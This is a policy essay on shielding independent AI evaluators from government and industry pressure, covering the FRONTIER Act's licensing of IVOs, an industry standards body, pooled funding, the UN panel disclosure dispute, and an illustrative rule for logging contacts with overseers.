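The main federal bill is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says private organizations licensed as IVOs would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were good enough, and other private auditors would check whether developers followed them.

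Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding "to ensure adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO would lose its licence if a change compromised that independence. These conditions are meant to protect IVOs from company pressure, although much of the pressure reported in 2026 came from government.

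The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay, notes that the Senate confirms Commerce's other under secretaries and that the bill authorises no money for this under secretary's office. The essay also claims that the bill never mentions CAISI, but Kalkar and colleagues say CAISI has a part in developing evaluation standards under the bill.

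Under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs an unusual incentive to keep warnings that developers wanted removed.

A government could use the same power to put pressure on an IVO. The bill counts a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which leaves a lot to judgment. An Under Secretary who disliked an IVO's criticism of a favoured company could hint that the IVO's licence was in doubt. A record of the IVO's contacts would have to cover the licensing official as well as the developers.

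Lawsuits are another way to threaten an IVO. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. By Dal Bó and colleagues' reasoning, this protection could help while experts disagree about what makes a good test, because courts would struggle to spot a false accusation.

### A standards authority run by the companies

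Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile planned a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He modelled it on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. He wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the organisation could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. This is a reasonable argument, given how little Congress spends on the Commerce Department's centre.

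*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. They dropped that idea when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear in late September. The account relies on unnamed sources, though OpenAI had already confirmed that the companies were working together.

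Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails and that the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own reasons to object, but he has a point. A compulsory testing programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales and 10% from one with $200 million. Large companies could sincerely support strict tests and still benefit from the damage to smaller rivals.

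A pressure disclosure rule would work poorly for this authority if it covered only outsiders, because companies could argue for weak rules as members, within the normal procedure, as on JTC 21. The authority would need to publish drafts, votes and the name of whoever proposed each change. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator that can examine its records. If the AI authority had no similar supervisor, the companies that fund it might also decide who sees its log.

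### Pooled funding and recorded disputes

Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the companies that pay for evaluations from the people who choose the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top rating. To avoid this, their scheme would work as follows:

1. A law makes AI companies pay fees in advance into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex work.
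2. Qualified IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan of the tests they would run.
3. A separately governed administrator assigns the work. The company can object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
4. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it concludes, and does not see the findings.
5. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

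This resembles the Gujarat reform more closely than any enacted law does, but nobody has tried it on AI evaluators, and several of the institutions it needs do not exist yet.

The test plans could also expose some pressure. The IVO records its plan before testing starts and has to justify later changes. If the plan lists 12 tests and the report gives only 11 results, the IVO must explain the missing one in writing. An evaluator can still leave a sensitive test out of the plan, so the record would not reveal every act of self-censorship.

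Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which would prevent a developer from passing by withholding information. Their plan to keep unresolved disputes visible would help the public less than it would help the company and the body that designates IVOs, which receive the full record. The public gets only a statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limits.

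Pooled funding has weaknesses too. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but this did not prevent the agency from working unusually closely with Biogen. Kalkar and colleagues put the fund's administrator under the body that designates IVOs, so a government that controlled this body could threaten every evaluator's income at once. They suggest protecting it from political shifts but leave how to contain political and ideological conflicts to further research.

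Voluntary funds are easier to set up but also easier for a company to abandon. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* favours mixing government and philanthropic money to reduce undue influence. Each funder would then have less power, but donors also have views about which risks evaluators should study.

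### The dispute over the UN panel

A dispute over the independence of the UN's scientific panel on AI is relevant to overseers because it concerns what such a body should reveal about who funds and appoints it. The panel itself isn't an overseer, since it doesn't test or certify systems. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and its preliminary report listed its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

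In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not published the amounts of the donations, any conditions on them or its members' interests. They asked for itemised declarations, and for records of the panel's deliberations and responses to expert feedback. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so she was unlikely to oppose having one.

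Other scientific bodies vary widely in how much they disclose. The European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, while a committee of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews them in confidence. The researchers preferred public declarations, but even these would not have revealed a phone call from a donor government. Publishing the conditions of a donation can reveal some pressure from donors, because a condition can be a written attempt to influence the work.

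They also thought that disclosure would not be enough, because it reveals influence without limiting it. To limit it, they wanted pooled contributions, rules that keep members with conflicts out of decisions, and a barrier between the panel and its UN secretariat. Their best example is the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and this influence continues even though it is well known.

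### An illustrative rule

The nearest published wording to a pressure disclosure rule for AI comes from an AI company, Anthropic. In June 2026 it proposed that the law require independent evaluation and leave evaluators mostly free to publish concerns, including about "the developer's conduct in connection with the review process". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal. The proposal would allow evaluators to disclose pressure but not require them to, so an evaluator that wanted access to the next model might stay quiet.

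A full rule would have to settle which contacts count, who reports them and when, what officials may withhold, who checks the record and how the law protects people who report. The following version is illustrative:

1. Staff log every non-public contact about a current evaluation, or about the overseer's money, staff, access or publications, with anyone who has no part in its written procedure for findings. This includes their own superiors.
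2. They also log any outside decision that changes the overseer's leadership, budget, reporting line, access to models or freedom to publish.
3. They flag an entry if a reasonable person would conclude that someone meant to change a finding, its timing or its publication by means other than evidence.
4. Staff file within two working days. The outsider files a separate account within five, naming who made any decision and giving the reason.
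5. Each entry goes immediately to a custodian outside the overseer's chain of command, such as a legislature's audit office.
6. The custodian publishes an entry with the finding it concerns, or after 90 days if that is sooner. It may withhold sensitive details for up to a year at a time, but it must publish how many entries it has shortened or held back, and why.
7. Every year the custodian compares a sample of entries with calendars and phone records, and surveys staff anonymously.
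8. Staff may report directly to the custodian, whatever their contracts say. Anyone who dismisses a staff member or reduces an evaluator's access within a year of a flagged entry must give the custodian a written reason.

Staff log ordinary contacts as well as suspicious ones because the Biogen case and the presidents' diaries showed the value of a full record. Logging every contact also makes reporting less confrontational, since a director can record a minister's call without accusing him of anything. She can use the separate flag to add an accusation if she thinks it is justified.

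Both sides report because whoever writes a record chooses its wording. If the minister writes that he asked about progress and the director writes that he asked her to wait until after a summit, readers will at least know that they disagree. The two-day deadline follows the rule for reporting interference at aircraft manufacturers. It gives staff less time to forget the details or decide that an entry isn't worth the trouble.

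The secrecy terms in the illustrative rule borrow from SB 813, which lets IVOs redact trade secrets and security information but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. The rule adds an outside custodian so that the person who wants something kept secret isn't the one who decides whether to withhold it.

Protecting people who report pressure is harder. AB 1405 stops an audit firm from punishing its employees, but a developer can punish the whole firm by giving it less time with the next model. Requiring the developer to explain the reduction would not prevent this, though it would make inventing an excuse riskier. AIWI, which works on whistleblower protection, recommends that the law also protect people who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. A tester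 might need that protection if the custodian ignored her report.

A law could impose the rule on public bodies and the companies they test. A private evaluator such as METR could adopt parts of it, but companies would have to accept the reporting duties in their contracts with the evaluator.

### Four events under the rule

Under the proposed rule, Collin Burns's removal in April would have produced an entry about the change of director, and Commerce would have had to name whoever made the decision and give a reason. That might have settled whether the White House forced him out, as unnamed sources claimed, or the department changed its mind. The entry would not prove the motive, because an official could truthfully write that he wanted a different director without mentioning Anthropic. The rule would also not cover a conversation between the White House and the Commerce Secretary in which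 nobody contacted the centre.

The rule would help most with the reported halt to publication in June. The entry would show who gave the instruction, whether it was a request or an order, what authority the official cited and when it would end. It could also show whether assessments of Chinese models were exempt. If officials gave the instruction on 1 June and the entry became public 90 days later, on 30 August, it would have appeared almost twelve weeks after The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June. But it would have provided an official account, with names, that the White House could not simply decline to discuss. The unpublished assessments would have stayed secret.

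The informal reporting line of the autumn is harder to record because it was an ongoing arrangement rather than a single request. The centre's staff would log the date it began and whom they now had to report to. Later entries might show that contact with a White House office had risen from two calls a month to twenty. The rule covers superiors because otherwise an official could avoid being logged by becoming the director's boss. The rule would still miss proposals that staff stopped making once they knew who would read their work, and casual remarks that nobody thought to log.

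The final event is partly hypothetical, because Anthropic has kept the right to approve what its newest evaluators publish, but there are no reports that it has used this right to block a finding. If it did, the evaluator would log the subject of the finding, the date of the refusal and the company's reason. The company could not use confidentiality terms to hide the refusal, so the public would learn that an unpublished finding existed, but might not learn what it was if the company's security reasons were sound. The log would also omit any finding that the evaluator never drafted because it expected a refusal.

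### Objections to such a rule

Technical staff need to talk freely. An engineer who notices that a test cuts off a model's answers can now tell the evaluator in a two-line message. If she expects the message to be published, she may send it to her company's lawyers first, and a ten-minute repair could take two weeks. The Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts is a reason to take this risk seriously. The rule could reduce it by publishing only the date, participants and subject of a technical exchange, along with the evidence for any correction that changed a finding. Keeping the log should take little time. A team with 40 outside contacts a week would spend two hours on it if each contact took three minutes to record. Legal review would probably take longer than that, and some useful conversations would never take place.

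Security agencies have another reason for concern, because an entry can reveal a secret even without technical details. If an entry shows that an intelligence agency called a testing institute three times in the week after a model's release, an attacker may guess that the model can do something dangerous. The custodian could hide the agency's name and combine several months of such contacts into one figure. This protects the secret but makes the entry much less useful, so the custodian should do it only in cases such as when developers are still repairing a weakness.

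Wagner's work suggests that important entries would be hard to find among trivial ones. The flags could help. Suppose an overseer logs 2,000 contacts a year, of which 20 involve serious pressure. If staff flag 80% of the serious contacts and mistakenly flag 5% of the rest, they will flag 16 serious contacts and 99 others. A journalist would then have 115 entries to read instead of 2,000, and about one in seven would be serious. Staff would have missed four serious cases, so the custodian would still need to publish a searchable version of the full log. The mistaken flags also matter, because most of the flagged callers would have done nothing wrong.

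People could also use the log for political attacks. Even if the director recorded everything fairly, an opposition politician might announce that a minister had contacted the institute 60 times, without mentioning that 55 of the calls were about office space. Separate accounts from both sides and the custodian's comparison with phone records would discourage selective logging, but they can't stop someone from quoting an accurate number misleadingly. The rule should therefore call its entries "contacts", not "pressure", and require the caller's account to be published beside the flag. Even so, ministers would avoid some overseers before an election, and those overseers would lose useful guidance.

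The hardest case is an overseer whose own superior applies the pressure. A Commerce Secretary could tell the director of the department's centre not to log a call, replace her if she did, or withdraw the rule if it were only an internal policy. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position. Congress could make the duty harder to evade by putting it in a statute and requiring that every entry be copied to the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss.

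This arrangement might face a legal challenge if an arm of Congress decided what an executive agency could publish. A more cautious version would leave publication to the agency and let the auditors keep copies, check for omissions and report to Congress. That version would depend on Congress being interested enough to ask questions. In Britain, a parliamentary committee could receive AISI's entries, but a government with a large majority might easily keep the committee quiet.

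A superior can also avoid creating an entry by choosing a director who already agrees with him. The rule would record the appointment, but he might never need to make an improper call to her. In that case, other overseers who test the same model would be better protection, if they answered to someone else.
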